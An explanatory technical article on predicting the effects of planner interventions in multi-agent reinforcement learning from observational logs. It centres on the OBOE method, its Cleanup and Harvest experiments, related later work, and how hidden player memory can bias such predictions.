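# Choosing interventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning from observational data

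## The planner's problem and the terms needed to state it

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of groups of agents, usually computer programs, that learn by trial and error to collect reward in a shared environment. Each agent learns for its own benefit, which can lead to a poor outcome for the group. The agents may exhaust a shared resource, or a few of them may end up with nearly everything. A central planner that is not one of the agents can sometimes improve the outcome by changing the agents' environment or incentives. Often, though, the planner must predict the effect of each available change using only records of how the agents behaved without intervention.

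A planner has recordings of many people moving through a building with an awkward escape route, and enough money to remove one interior wall. None of the recordings shows the building with that wall removed. Kramár, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2020) framed the planner's problem this way in *Should I tear down this wall?* and tested a solution in grid worlds, where simulated players collect apples and walls limit who can reach them.

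### The game and its players

Researchers call such a setting a Markov game. At each step the game is in some state $s$, which includes where the players stand, where the walls are and which apples are ripe. Each of the $N$ players chooses an action. The state and the actions together determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that, given the current state and actions, the earlier history does not help predict what happens next.

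A player usually sees only part of the state, such as a window of squares around it. Its policy is the rule that turns what it sees into a probability for each action. Its return is the total reward it collects over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{i,t}$$

While they learn, agents normally try to maximize a discounted version of this sum, in which a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) sets $\gamma$ to 0.99, so an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now.

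Each of their agents keeps an estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ of the discounted reward it will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The agent then corrects the estimate in the light of what it experiences:

$$Q_i^{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left(r_i + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(s',b)\right)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $b$ is any action the agent could take there, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes a random one. A procedure like this, which changes an agent's policy in response to rewards, is called a learning rule. The formula has no term for the other agents, so each agent treats the others as part of its environment. This is called independent learning. The environment keeps changing even when the map and the rules stay the same, because the other agents are learning too.

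Self-interested learning does the most harm in social dilemmas. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Mutual cooperation is better for each player than mutual defection, better than being exploited, and better on average than taking turns at exploiting each other (3 against 2). Yet each player has two motives to defect. One is greed, because defecting against a cooperator yields 4 instead of 3, and the other is fear, because defecting against a defector yields 1 instead of 0. A game is a social dilemma if it meets the three conditions on mutual cooperation and gives players at least one of these motives.

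In a Markov game, only a whole policy can be called cooperative or not, because no single action amounts to cooperating. Leibo and colleagues therefore call a game a sequential social dilemma when the long-run payoffs of cooperative and defecting policies satisfy the same inequalities. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) divides these games into public goods dilemmas, where somebody has to make a sacrifice to provide something everyone enjoys, and commons dilemmas, where everyone draws on a resource that can run out. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built a commons dilemma in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Apples regrow faster when there are more apples nearby, and if the agents pick an area clean, nothing grows there again until the episode ends.

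### Scoring the group

One player's return is a poor guide to how the group is doing, so the planner needs a social metric, a number computed from all the returns together. The plainest is their sum. For inequality the usual choice is the Gini index, which adds up the gaps between all pairs of agents and scales the total by the amount there was to share:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i<j}|R_i - R_j|}{N\,(R_1 + \dots + R_N)}$$

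Suppose four agents would collect 2, 4, 6 and 8 apples if the planner removed wall A, and 4 apples each if it removed wall B. With wall A removed, the six pairs differ by 2, 4, 6, 2, 4 and 2, so the numerator is 20 (the condition $i<j$ counts each pair once). The denominator is 4 × 20 = 80, so the index is 0.25. With wall B removed, the index is 0. If one agent took all 20 apples, it would be 0.75, the maximum for four agents. The choice of wall depends on the planner's objective, and the logs cannot determine which objective it should have. A planner that maximises the sum would remove wall A, because that yields 20 apples rather than 16, while a planner that minimises inequality would remove wall B.

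The Gini index is undefined when the returns sum to zero and hard to interpret when some are negative, as can happen in games with fines. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) adds a small constant to the average in the denominator so that the index is defined when nobody has anything. Perolat and colleagues report equality as one minus the Gini index. They also track total reward; sustainability, the average time at which rewards arrive; and peace, which falls as agents remove one another from the game.

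### What the planner can change

An intervention is a change that the planner imposes, rather than one that arises in ordinary play. It can act on the state, the rewards, or the rules and the set of agents.

The planner intervenes on the state by changing the current situation and letting the game continue. Kramár and colleagues did this by moving players, waste and apples partway through an episode, and in another game by adding or removing walls. The players' policies did not change.

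An intervention on the rewards might be a subsidy for cleaning up or a fine for overharvesting. An agent whose training has ended will not respond to it unless the agent observes the payments, because its policy maps observations to actions and does not take the reward as an input. If the payments are not observed, the subsidy changes the returns but not behaviour. Rewards change behaviour through learning, so steering, the repeated adjustment of incentives while agents learn, is a different task from choosing a wall.

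Interventions on the rules include changing how fast resources grow, what agents may do and the number of agents. In the apple games, players carry a beam that temporarily puts another player out of action. Leibo and colleagues varied the regrowth time of the apples and the length of the time-out, and agents trained with scarce apples or long time-outs became highly aggressive. Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent learned to keep the others out of a territory and collected more apples than they did.

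Whether a wall belongs to the state or to the rules depends on the records. Kramár and colleagues generated new maps for their wall experiments, so the layout varied between episodes and was part of the recorded state. In a real building whose walls have never moved, the layout is in effect a rule. The planner can't learn what walls do from logs in which the layout never varies, unless it also has recordings from other buildings.

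### Logs of finished agents and logs of learning agents

Logs are recorded states, actions and rewards. It matters a good deal at what point in the agents' training somebody recorded them.

If training ended before the episodes were logged, the same policies produced every episode. A planner can learn from these logs what these particular agents collect from a given state onward, and it can try to extend that to an altered state. It cannot learn how the agents came to behave as they do, or what they would do after more training.

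A record of the training itself can look very different. Perolat and colleagues found three phases in theirs. For roughly the first 900 episodes the agents wandered about, apples stayed plentiful and the total harvest was close to its best. Then the agents became so good at harvesting that they emptied the stock in every episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, because the agents had learned to hit each other with the beam. An agent that is hit sits out 25 steps, so fewer agents harvest at any one time and the apples can grow back.

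Logs of the fully trained agents would record a prosperous and quarrelsome group, but not the collapse or what ended it. A planner using only those logs might well decide to ban the beam. But when the researchers trained agents without the beam, the learned policies were much less sustainable.

A drawback of the training record is that the same state leads to different returns at episode 500 and episode 1,200, because the agents' policies have changed by then. A forward return predictor is a model that estimates, from the current state, the reward each agent will still collect. If the planner trained one on the whole record, its estimates would average over returns from policies the agents no longer use. The record does suit questions about learning, namely how behaviour responds to rewards and where a group is likely to settle.

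The timing of the intervention matters in the same way. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes interventions made before the agents select their policies, which the agents can adapt to, from those made after. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) adds mixed cases, in which each agent responds only to the interventions it can see. Perolat and colleagues also compared four maps, one of them without interior walls, and found more inequality where the layout allowed players to shut others out. This is evidence about groups that learned on each map, but we can infer little from it about the effect of removing a wall after a group has learned with it in place.

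### Seeing and doing

Even with unlimited logs of the right kind, the frequency of an outcome in the records may not equal its probability when the planner acts. Let $Y$ denote the outcome, such as the Gini index at the end of the episode. Then $P(Y \mid S = s)$ is the distribution of $Y$ among the recorded cases in which the state was $s$, while $P(Y \mid do(S = s))$ is the distribution that would follow if the planner set the state to $s$, regardless of what would otherwise have produced that state.

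To define the effect of doing, one needs a model of how the records come about. A structural causal model has four parts:

- background variables, which lie outside the model and which nobody records;
- the recorded variables;
- a function for each recorded variable, which computes it from other variables, recorded or not;
- a probability distribution over the background variables.

Drawing the background variables at random and applying the functions in order produces one entry in the logs. The intervention $do(X = x)$ replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves everything else unchanged.

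*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates the difference with a clinic whose patients' ages are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients aged 0.8 or more and treatment 1 to the rest. A patient given treatment 0 recovers if younger than 0.4. The cutoff for treatment 1 is lower by some amount, say 0.1, so treatment 0 is better.

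| | Recovered, among those who received it in the logs | Would recover, if everyone received it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0% | 40% |
| Treatment 1 | 37.5% | 30% |

Nobody on treatment 0 recovers in the logs, because the physicians gave it only to patients too old to benefit. If the logs leave out age, ranking the treatments by their logged recovery rates reverses the correct order. Age is then a hidden common cause, an unrecorded variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. In the planner's problem, the state takes the place of the treatment. If wardens open a partition whenever they expect a crowd, open partitions will coincide with slow exits in the logs, even if opening the partition gets everybody out faster.

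A better analysis of the same logs would not fix this. Suppose there is a second clinic where age makes no difference and physicians give treatment 0 to a randomly chosen fifth of the patients. Treatment 0 never works there, and treatment 1 cures 37.5% of patients at random. The second clinic's logs of treatments and recoveries have the same frequencies as the first clinic's, but treatment 1 really is better there.

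An effect is identified when the distribution of the logs and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. The effect in the clinic is not identified, and data from more patients would not change that. If we assume that no hidden variable influences both treatment and recovery, the effect is identified and equals the recorded frequency. Bareinboim and colleagues state a similar result for sequential decisions. If there may be hidden causes, then for any model there is another that produces the same transitions and average rewards in the logs but different ones under intervention.

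### Why use logs at all

A planner that can experiment on the live agents avoids most of this problem, because it can make each change and measure the result. A planner with a faithful simulator can do the same in software. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) describes a planner that allocates a common resource among players, and reports results with both virtual players and human participants. In the first experiment, the planner's allocations produced a surplus about 150% greater than the best of the simpler rules, with a Gini index just over 0.2.

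Such trials are feasible when the intervention is a number on a screen, but harder when it has to be built. Kramár and colleagues give the example of a town considering a roundabout. Building it and counting accidents would be the cleanest test, but few towns could afford to do that for every junction. A traffic simulator is expensive to design, and its assumptions may fail in bad weather or when electric scooters appear. Recordings of ordinary traffic are plentiful, and Kramár and colleagues' method, OBOE, predicts outcomes from such recordings alone.

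A planner that takes this route has to rely on four assumptions:

1. The recorded state is complete, so that no hidden common cause influences both the state and the later outcome.
2. Situations like the one the intervention creates also occur in the logs, a condition known as overlap.
3. The prediction takes in interference, meaning that a change made to one agent can alter what the others collect.
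4. The agents' policies stay fixed, so that they follow the same rule of behaviour after the intervention as before it.

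## Predicting the effect of a change from play without it

OBOE (Optimize By Observational Extrapolation) replaces a question about an intervention with one that can be answered from ordinary recordings, which is how much reward players usually go on to collect from a given situation. Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model to predict this from recordings of play without interventions. They then applied the model to situations they had altered and picked the alteration with the best predicted outcome for the group.

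### From recordings to a choice

The method has five steps:

1. Record many episodes in which nobody intervenes.
2. Train a forward return predictor on the recordings.
3. When the time comes to decide, copy the current state once for each candidate intervention and edit the copy accordingly, for instance by deleting a wall.
4. For each edited copy, predict what every player will still collect, and add what that player has collected so far.
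5. Compute the social metric from these totals and choose the candidate with the best value.

Every step of a recorded episode supplies training examples for the predictor. The input is the state at step $t$, and the correct answer for player $i$ is the reward that this player went on to collect between then and the end of the episode. Training adjusts the network so as to reduce the average squared difference between its predictions and the correct answers. The prediction that makes this difference smallest is the average future return over all cases with that state:

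$$\hat R^{>t}(s;i) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{u=t+1}^{T} r_{i,u} \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right]$$

In a game with hundreds of squares, the same state rarely occurs twice, so the network has to estimate this average from similar states.

Let $s'_a(s)$ be the state that results from applying intervention $a$ to state $s$, and let $R_i^{\le t}$ be the reward player $i$ has collected up to step $t$. The predicted value of the social metric $M$ is then

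$$\hat Q(s_t,a) = M\Big(R_1^{\le t} + \hat R^{>t}\big(s'_a(s_t);1\big),\ \dots,\ R_N^{\le t} + \hat R^{>t}\big(s'_a(s_t);N\big)\Big)$$

The planner computes this number for every candidate, including doing nothing. It chooses the candidate with the largest value, or the smallest if the aim is to lower the metric.

In an invented example, three players have collected 12, 6 and 0 apples partway through an episode. The planner can remove wall A or wall B.

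| Player | So far | Predicted after removing A | Predicted after removing B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 11 | 6 | 23 | 18 |
| 2 | 6 | 11 | 10 | 17 | 16 |
| 3 | 0 | 11 | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Sum | 18 | 33 | 30 | 51 | 48 |

The predicted harvest is 51 apples with wall A removed and 48 with wall B removed, so a planner maximizing the harvest removes wall A. The predicted gaps between pairs of players' harvests add up to 24 with wall A removed and 8 with wall B removed. The Gini index is therefore 24 / (3 × 51) = 0.16 with wall A removed and 8 / (3 × 48) = 0.06 with wall B removed, so a planner minimizing the index removes wall B.

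The rewards collected so far affect the choice here, because player 3 has no apples yet and only removing wall B lets that player catch up. If only future rewards counted, the index would be 0 for removing wall A, which would give each player 11 apples, and 0.18 for removing wall B. When the metric is the sum, past rewards add the same 18 apples to every candidate and cannot affect the choice.

OBOE evaluates each candidate intervention with a single pass through a neural network, without simulating the rest of the episode or modelling the players' individual actions. It does not assume that the players are rational, because the recorded returns already reflect their habits, sensible or not. This distinguishes it from mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out how a change in payoffs will alter the behaviour of people who consistently pursue their interests.

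Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that $\hat Q$ estimates a causal effect from correlations, and they explain when this is legitimate. If the environment and its players together are Markov, an apple the planner puts on a square has the same consequences as one that grew there, so the average outcome in the logs is also the outcome to expect after the intervention. The predictor must also be accurate for the edited state, which it should be if the logs cover such states well. Neither condition held exactly in the experiments, because the players had some memory of earlier steps and some interventions produced layouts that the logs did not contain. The researchers chose to disregard a further small bias that arises when the metric is the Gini index.

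### Cleanup and Harvest

To test the method, the researchers needed games in which the effect of a change is hard to guess. The full state had to be recorded in a form that a programmer could edit, for example by deleting a wall or moving an apple. They also needed a simulator to check what each intervention would actually have done. Two five-player social dilemmas met these requirements.

Cleanup is a public goods dilemma. On a map of 18 by 25 squares, apples grow in a field on one side, and waste builds up at a constant rate in an aquifer on the other. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing above a certain level. Each episode starts with waste just above that level and no apples on the map, so someone has to clean before anyone can eat. Eating an apple earns one point and cleaning earns none, so players are tempted to stay in the field and leave the cleaning to others.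 Players can also fire a fining beam, which takes 50 points from the target and one from the player who fires it.

Standard learning rules do not produce players that handle this dilemma well, so the researchers trained two policies with modified rewards. The "prosocial" policy received an extra point for each unit of waste it cleaned, and the "antisocial" policy lost a point for each unit. The two policies learned together in groups of five, with one to four prosocial members. They were trained with advantage actor-critic, a common method that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate future reward. By the end of training, the groups were collecting close to the maximum number of apples.

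Harvest is a commons dilemma in which apples grow back only near other apples, as in the game by Perolat and colleagues. The apples grow in rooms in the four corners of a map of 35 by 23 squares. Players can guard a room with a beam that fines the target 30 points. A player who spares some apples so that more will grow may lose them to another player. Here too, the standard learning rules failed to produce sustainable behaviour. The researchers therefore made apples harder to pick during training where few were left. An attempt to pick an apple failed with probability $2^{-k}$ if $k$ apples remained within a distance of two squares and $k$ was less than three.

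The Harvest map changes each episode. A program draws the size of each room, the position of its entrance and the location of the apples. About one room in five has a wall with holes in it, and about three in ten have no walls.

Researchers still use both games as benchmarks. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rewrote them and several other dilemmas to run on graphics processors. They report that training is at least 50 times as fast as with the baselines for Melting Pot, an earlier collection of such games. When simulation is this fast, a planner has little practical need for OBOE, but researchers can use the games to check its choices before anyone relies on it where no simulator exists.

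### What the planner could do

The planner intervened once per episode, at a fixed time. In Cleanup, this was step 325 of 1,000, and the planner had three types of intervention. It could move one of the five players to one of seven fixed locations, which makes 36 options including doing nothing. It could shift the waste up, down, left, right or towards the middle of the aquifer, which makes 6 options, again including doing nothing. It could also shift the apples in the field in the same ways.

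In Harvest, the planner could add or remove a wall at step 30. A program generated 15 valid options for each episode instead of using a fixed list, because a wall on one map may be missing from the next and a new wall might land on a player. Doing nothing was the sixteenth option.

The researchers combined each of the five families with four goals (raising the total return, lowering it, raising the Gini index and lowering it), which gave 20 tasks. Half of the tasks have a harmful goal, either lowering the return or raising the Gini index. A government would not pursue these goals, but the tasks still test whether the predictor can distinguish between interventions.

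### Three networks that predict returns

For each game the researchers recorded about 200,000 episodes for training and another 1,000 for validation. They trained three types of network on the same recordings.

The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is the simplest model. It takes every feature of every player and map square as one long list of numbers, passes the list through a few layers, and outputs five predictions, one per player. Its design does not encode which entries describe neighbouring squares.

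The convolutional neural network (CNN) treats the map as an image. It applies the same three-by-three-square filter across the whole map, so if it learns to recognise a pattern in one corner, it can also recognise that pattern in another. An extra input marks the player whose return it should predict.

The relational forward model treats the game as a graph, that is, as a set of points with connections between them. Tacchetti, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced the design. Each player is a point, or node, and so is each relevant object or square. Every node has a connection to every player. A small network $\phi_e$ computes a "message" for each connection from the features of its two ends, and a second network $\phi_v$ combines the messages that arrive at a player with that player's own features:

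$$m_{j\to i} = \phi_e(v_j, v_i, u), \qquad \hat R_i = \phi_v\Big(v_i,\ \sum_j m_{j\to i},\ u\Big)$$

Here $v_j$ and $v_i$ are the features of the sending node and the receiving player, and $u$ holds information about the whole game, such as the time step. Because $\phi_e$ is the same for all connections, what the model learns about one player-apple pair applies to all of them. The format also makes interventions easy to enter. To remove a wall, the planner changes the label of one or more nodes from "wall" to "empty space".

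Tacchetti and colleagues instead wanted to find out what drives agents' behaviour. They recorded 500,000 episodes of trained agents in three small games. In one, Stag Hunt, an agent can pick apples alone or join a teammate to catch a stag, which is worth more. Their full model, which had a memory, unlike the one in OBOE, predicted the agents' actions in Stag Hunt for more steps before its first mistake than the rival designs did. The models that could not relate one entity to another did worst overall.

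They also trained a version to predict each agent's return to the end of the episode, and used it to measure how much one agent helps another. They computed the prediction for agent 1 twice, once with the connection from agent 2 and once without it. Around the time the two caught a stag, the prediction was higher with the connection. Deleting the connection only withholds information about agent 2, so the second prediction is an average over the places where agent 2 might be, given everything else in the state. The difference between the two predictions is therefore not the effect of taking agent 2 out of the game.

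As a precaution, Tacchetti and colleagues left out the connection between teammates in half of their training examples, so their model had already trained on graphs like the pruned one they later used. OBOE's networks trained only on unaltered play and received no edited states until they had to rank them.

### Planners for comparison

A result such as 44 more apples is hard to judge without knowing how much any planner could have gained. Kramár and colleagues therefore ran a separate evaluation, trying every available option in 1,000 new episodes of Cleanup and 5,000 of Harvest. After each option, they continued the episode five times with different random draws for the players' actions. For wall removal alone, this comes to 5,000 × 16 × 5 = 400,000 continuations. OBOE does not need these continuations, and to check it in practice, a planner would only have to carry out the interventions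 OBOE recommends and measure the result.

The evaluation supplied three planners to compare with OBOE:

- The random planner picks any option with equal probability, so its result is the average over all the options.
- The constant planner always makes the change that worked best on average, whatever the state. In Harvest the options differ from map to map, and the only one it can repeat is doing nothing.
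- The simulation planner tries each option in the true simulator. It averages four of the five continuations and picks the option with the best average.

The researchers computed the simulation planner's score from the fifth continuation, not from the four used to choose an option. Chance plays a large part in these games, so the option with the best average over four runs probably benefited from luck, and scoring it on those same runs would make its score too high.

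With these planners in place, the effectiveness of OBOE on a task is

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{\bar M_{\text{OBOE}} - \bar M_{\text{random}}}{\bar M_{\text{simulation}} - \bar M_{\text{random}}}$$

where each $\bar M$ is the average value of the metric that a planner achieves. OBOE scores 0% if it does no better than a random choice and 100% if it matches the simulation planner. A score above 100% is possible, because four noisy runs per option do not always reveal the best one.

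### Which tasks were worth scoring

The formula is unreliable when the simulation planner barely beats chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. The researchers kept a task only if the simulation planner did significantly better than both the random and the constant planner. Five of the 20 tasks failed the comparison with the random planner, including all four that involved moving apples, and four more failed the one with the constant planner. That left 11 tasks, 4 in Cleanup and 7 in Harvest.

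None of the tasks of raising the total return in Cleanup were kept. When the simulation planner could move players, it raised the total by 12.6, while making the same move every time raised it by 11.3. When it could move waste, it raised the total by 23.6, less than the 29.1 from making the same move every time. All of these gains are small next to the usual total of 1,570.2, perhaps because the players were already collecting nearly as many apples as the game allows. So all the evidence that OBOE can increase a group's total reward comes from Harvest.

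Dropping tasks in which a constant choice does well has a drawback. The researchers found the best constant choice by trying every option in every evaluation episode, which a planner that has only logs cannot do. It would be useful to know whether OBOE can work out from logs alone that the waste should always move in a certain direction, but the filtered results don't measure this.

### What the experiments found

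The table gives the average effect of each planner's choices on the 11 tasks, compared with doing nothing. In the recordings without interventions, Cleanup had an average total return of 1,570.2 and an average Gini index of 0.1966, while Harvest had an average total return of 584.6 and an average Gini index of 0.3139.

| Game and change | Goal | Random | Simulation | MLP | CNN | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
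| Cleanup, move a player | Lower total | −4.5 | −71.8 | −60.6 | −95.0 | −96.7 |
| Cleanup, move a player | Lower Gini | +0.0026 | −0.0039 | −0.0002 | −0.0050 | −0.0034 |
| Cleanup, move a player | Raise Gini | +0.0026 | +0.0481 | +0.0198 | +0.0485 | +0.0464 |
| Cleanup, move waste | Lower total | +6.8 | −14.1 | −8.5 | −19.8 | −7.8 |
| Harvest, add a wall | Lower total | −1.5 | −99.1 | −12.1 | −26.3 | −26.0 |
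| Harvest, add a wall | Raise total | −1.5 | +71.2 | +6.5 | 0.0 | +13.4 |
| Harvest, add a wall | Lower Gini | +0.0152 | −0.0219 | +0.0156 | +0.0185 | +0.0028 |
| Harvest, add a wall | Raise Gini | +0.0152 | +0.0993 | +0.0240 | +0.0262 | +0.0433 |
| Harvest, remove a wall | Raise total | +12.9 | +37.8 | +31.2 | +42.3 | +44.4 |
| Harvest, remove a wall | Lower Gini | −0.0007 | −0.0093 | −0.0138 | −0.0032 | −0.0054 |
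| Harvest, remove a wall | Raise Gini | −0.0007 | +0.0092 | −0.0025 | −0.0036 | +0.0041 |

Averaged over all tasks and all three networks, OBOE was 56% as effective as the simulation planner. This result is striking, as Kramár and colleagues say, because the networks had never received an altered state and the simulation planner could try every option four times. The averages for each network, calculated from the table, are 43% for the MLP, 57% for the CNN and 67% for the relational model. The relational model beat the random planner on every task, while the MLP and the CNN each did worse than random on two tasks.

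The best result for the group's welfare came from removing walls in Harvest. Removing the walls picked by the relational model raised the total return by 44.4 on average, or 7.6% of the usual 584.6. Removing a random wall raised it by 12.9, so the choice of wall accounts for 31.5 of the 44.4. The simulation planner gained 37.8, which is 24.9 more than random removal, so the relational model's effectiveness on this task is 31.5 / 24.9, or 127%.

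The effects on inequality were small. The largest reduction any network achieved was 0.0138, from a usual index of 0.3139. The simulation planner's largest reduction with these interventions was only 0.0219. Making the group markedly more equal would have required other interventions, however good the predictions were.

The average of 56% covers a very wide spread. Of the 33 scores, 8 are above 100% and 4 are below zero, and scores were generally much lower for adding walls than for the other changes. If we count every score above 100% as exactly 100%, the average falls to 49%. The tasks with harmful goals do not account for the result, since the average is 58% on the five tasks where the planner was trying to help the group and 54% on the six where it was trying to do damage. (All the figures in this paragraph are calculations from the table.)

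The method works even though its predictions for any one player are not very precise. For the CNN in Harvest, the average squared error on the validation episodes was 1,205, or a typical error of about 35 points per player. An average player collects only about 117 points per episode, and the gain of 44.4 from removing a wall is about 9 points per player. Much of the error, though, comes from luck later in the episode that no predictor could foresee. The planner doesn't need to predict this luck because it only has to rank the options by total return, and an error that raises or lowers the predictions for all the options equally doesn't change the ranking.

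For the same reason, the most accurate predictor does not necessarily lead to the best choices. The CNN had the lowest validation error in both games, but the relational model led to better choices on average.

| Average squared error in ordinary play | MLP | CNN | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 775 | 748 | 757 |
| Harvest | 1,485 | 1,205 | 1,291 |

This is a problem for a planner that has only logs, because it can measure accuracy only in ordinary play. If it had chosen among the three networks by that accuracy, it would have picked the CNN. Two games are not enough to conclude that relational models are better in general, as Kramár and colleagues warn.

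They also suggest using OBOE where a simulator exists but takes a lot of computation to run. The predictor could quickly narrow a long list of options to the most promising ones, which the simulator would then test. This would help most when there are many options or when chance plays a large role, because comparing every option in the simulator would then take many runs. The paper has no experiment on this combination.

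### What has followed since 2020

OBOE dates from 2020 and used small networks, with no more than 128 units in any layer of the MLP or the relational model. Kramár and colleagues published the work in a workshop volume in 2021. No later paper appears to have repeated the experiment or extended it to larger predictors or to players controlled by language models, though somebody may have done so under another name. Several papers from 2026 come close, but they study different agents or use different data.

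The closest work is *Digital Twins for Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026), which also uses a learned graph model to choose a change to a group. Nguyen and Nguyen's model predicts every agent's next state, and they run it forward step by step under each candidate change, such as removing a connection between two agents. They score a planner by the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that it achieves. OBOE's effectiveness is calculated the same way, except that their benchmark is the option that really was best. In a network of oscillators, where the goal was to make the agents move in step, their best planner scored about 99%.

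The problem was easier, however, because the oscillators follow fixed equations, whereas OBOE's players had learned their behaviour by trial and error. The connections between the oscillators also change during normal operation, so a missing connection is not unusual for the model. In a chaotic system, the same planner did hardly better than chance, although the candidate changes there made little difference to the outcome anyway.

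Nguyen and Nguyen also show that the change a model predicts most accurately can be a poor choice. They measured a planner's regret, meaning how far its choice falls short of the best one. With a simplified model of the oscillators, choosing the change with the best predicted outcome gave a regret of 0.019, against 0.090 for a random choice. Choosing the change whose consequences the model could track most accurately gave a regret of 0.173, almost twice that of a random choice.

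Other recent methods, unlike OBOE, learn from data that already contain interventions. *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) presents a model that predicts how something spreads through a network, for instance after a health service has immunised some of the network's members. The model is trained on records of what happened under such actions. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh (2026) has the agents act at random some of the time while their behaviour is recorded. The more randomly they acted, the better the resulting model predicted what would happen once they behaved differently. Ghosh argues that if agents always do the same thing in the same situation, the records cannot be used to separate the effect of an action from the agents' reasons for taking it. However, a planner that can tell the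 agents to act at random is no longer working from play without intervention.

The closest work with language-model agents is *CAMO* (2026), which learns a causal graph of how individual behaviour in a simulated society produces a collective outcome. One experiment tests whether the graph ranks the effective interventions first among 12 candidates, many of which the researchers expect to have little or no effect. The researchers determine which are effective by running each one several times in the simulation, much as in the evaluation of OBOE.

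*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in versions of Cleanup and Harvest whose rules the players had to discover. In the main experiment, each team consisted of five copies of one model and played the same map five times. In Harvest, all of these teams eventually used up the apples, and so did a mixed team of five different models. These experiments had no planner, but a planner might well be able to help a group that exhausts its resource.

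To apply OBOE to such a group, a researcher would have to record the models' notes as well as the map. The models write notes during play and carry a summary of them into the next round, so two rounds can begin with the same map and go differently because the notes differ.

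## Hidden causes: when a prediction from logs is not the effect of acting

Anything that influences play but is missing from the logs, such as the notes that language models carry between rounds, can make a forward return predictor misleading, however accurate it is on ordinary play. The predictor estimates the return players usually collect from a state that arose on its own, while the planner needs the return they will collect from a state it has just created. Kramár and colleagues argue that the two are equal if the environment and its players together are Markov. The argument is valid, but the Markov condition is a strong assumption.

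### The argument and its premises

Let $s$ be the current state, $s'$ the state after the planner's change, and $Y$ the outcome from then on, such as a player's later return. The argument runs:

1. The recorded state contains everything about the present that shapes the future.
2. The intervention changes only that state.
3. Therefore $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(s')] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid s']$.

To see where each premise comes in, let $H$ stand for whatever the logs omit, such as what the players remember, and let $h$ be one of its possible values. Among the recorded cases with state $s'$, the average outcome is

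$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s'] = \sum_h P(h \mid s')\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s', h]$$

If the planner turns $s$ into $s'$, the average outcome is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(s') \text{ in } s] = \sum_h P(h \mid s)\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s', h]$$

The second formula depends on the second premise. Because the intervention changes only the recorded state, the players keep the memories they had in $s$, so the weights are $P(h \mid s)$. The policies and the rules also stay the same, so a given combination of $s'$ and $h$ leads to the same average outcome as in the logs.

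The two sums differ only in their weights, and the first premise makes the weights irrelevant. If the state already contains everything that shapes the future, then $h$ adds nothing, every $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s', h]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s']$, and both sums come to that number. Without the first premise, the prediction for the changed state is off by

$$\sum_h \big[P(h \mid s') - P(h \mid s)\big]\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s', h]$$

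This error is zero if $h$ does not influence the outcome, or if $h$ has the same distribution in $s$ and $s'$. It is also zero when the planner does nothing, because then $s' = s$. The error can change the ranking of the options because it affects only those that change the state, and some of those more than others.

### What the players remember

Suppose that players in a game who come across a certain wall early in an episode usually walk around it and find an orchard. Let $h = 1$ if a player remembers the orchard and $h = 0$ if not. From a given point partway through the episode, a player who remembers the orchard will collect 10 more apples and any other player will collect none, so the later return is $10h$. The wall itself does not affect how many apples a player collects.

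| | Wall there from the start | No wall | Wall built partway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a player remembers the orchard | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average later return | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The logs contain only the first two cases. On a map without the wall, the planner predicts a return of 8 with the wall and 2 without it, so it expects to gain 6 apples per player by building it. But building the wall does not put the orchard into anyone's memory, so the average return stays at 2 and the true gain is 0. If moving some apples would have gained 3, the planner has passed up the better option. More episodes would make the estimates of 8 and 2 more precise but would not correct this error.

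If a program draws the layout at random at the start of each episode, 6 is the effect on the later return of having had the wall there all along, not the effect of changing the layout now. The hidden common cause is what happened earlier in the episode, which determines both whether there is a wall now and what the players have had a chance to learn.

### Memory in the OBOE experiments

The players in Cleanup and Harvest have memories of this sort. Each sees a 15-by-15 window of squares, and its policy is a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers from one step to the next and can therefore retain information about things no longer in view. The predictor does not receive these numbers. Kramár and colleagues identify these numbers as the only way their games depart from the Markov property.

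In Harvest the planner acts at step 30 of 1,000, when the players have had little time to form memories. In Cleanup it acts at step 325, when memory could matter more. In the logs, a player at the aquifer has usually walked there, perhaps to clean, but a player whom the planner moves there from the field arrives with the memory of someone who was picking apples.

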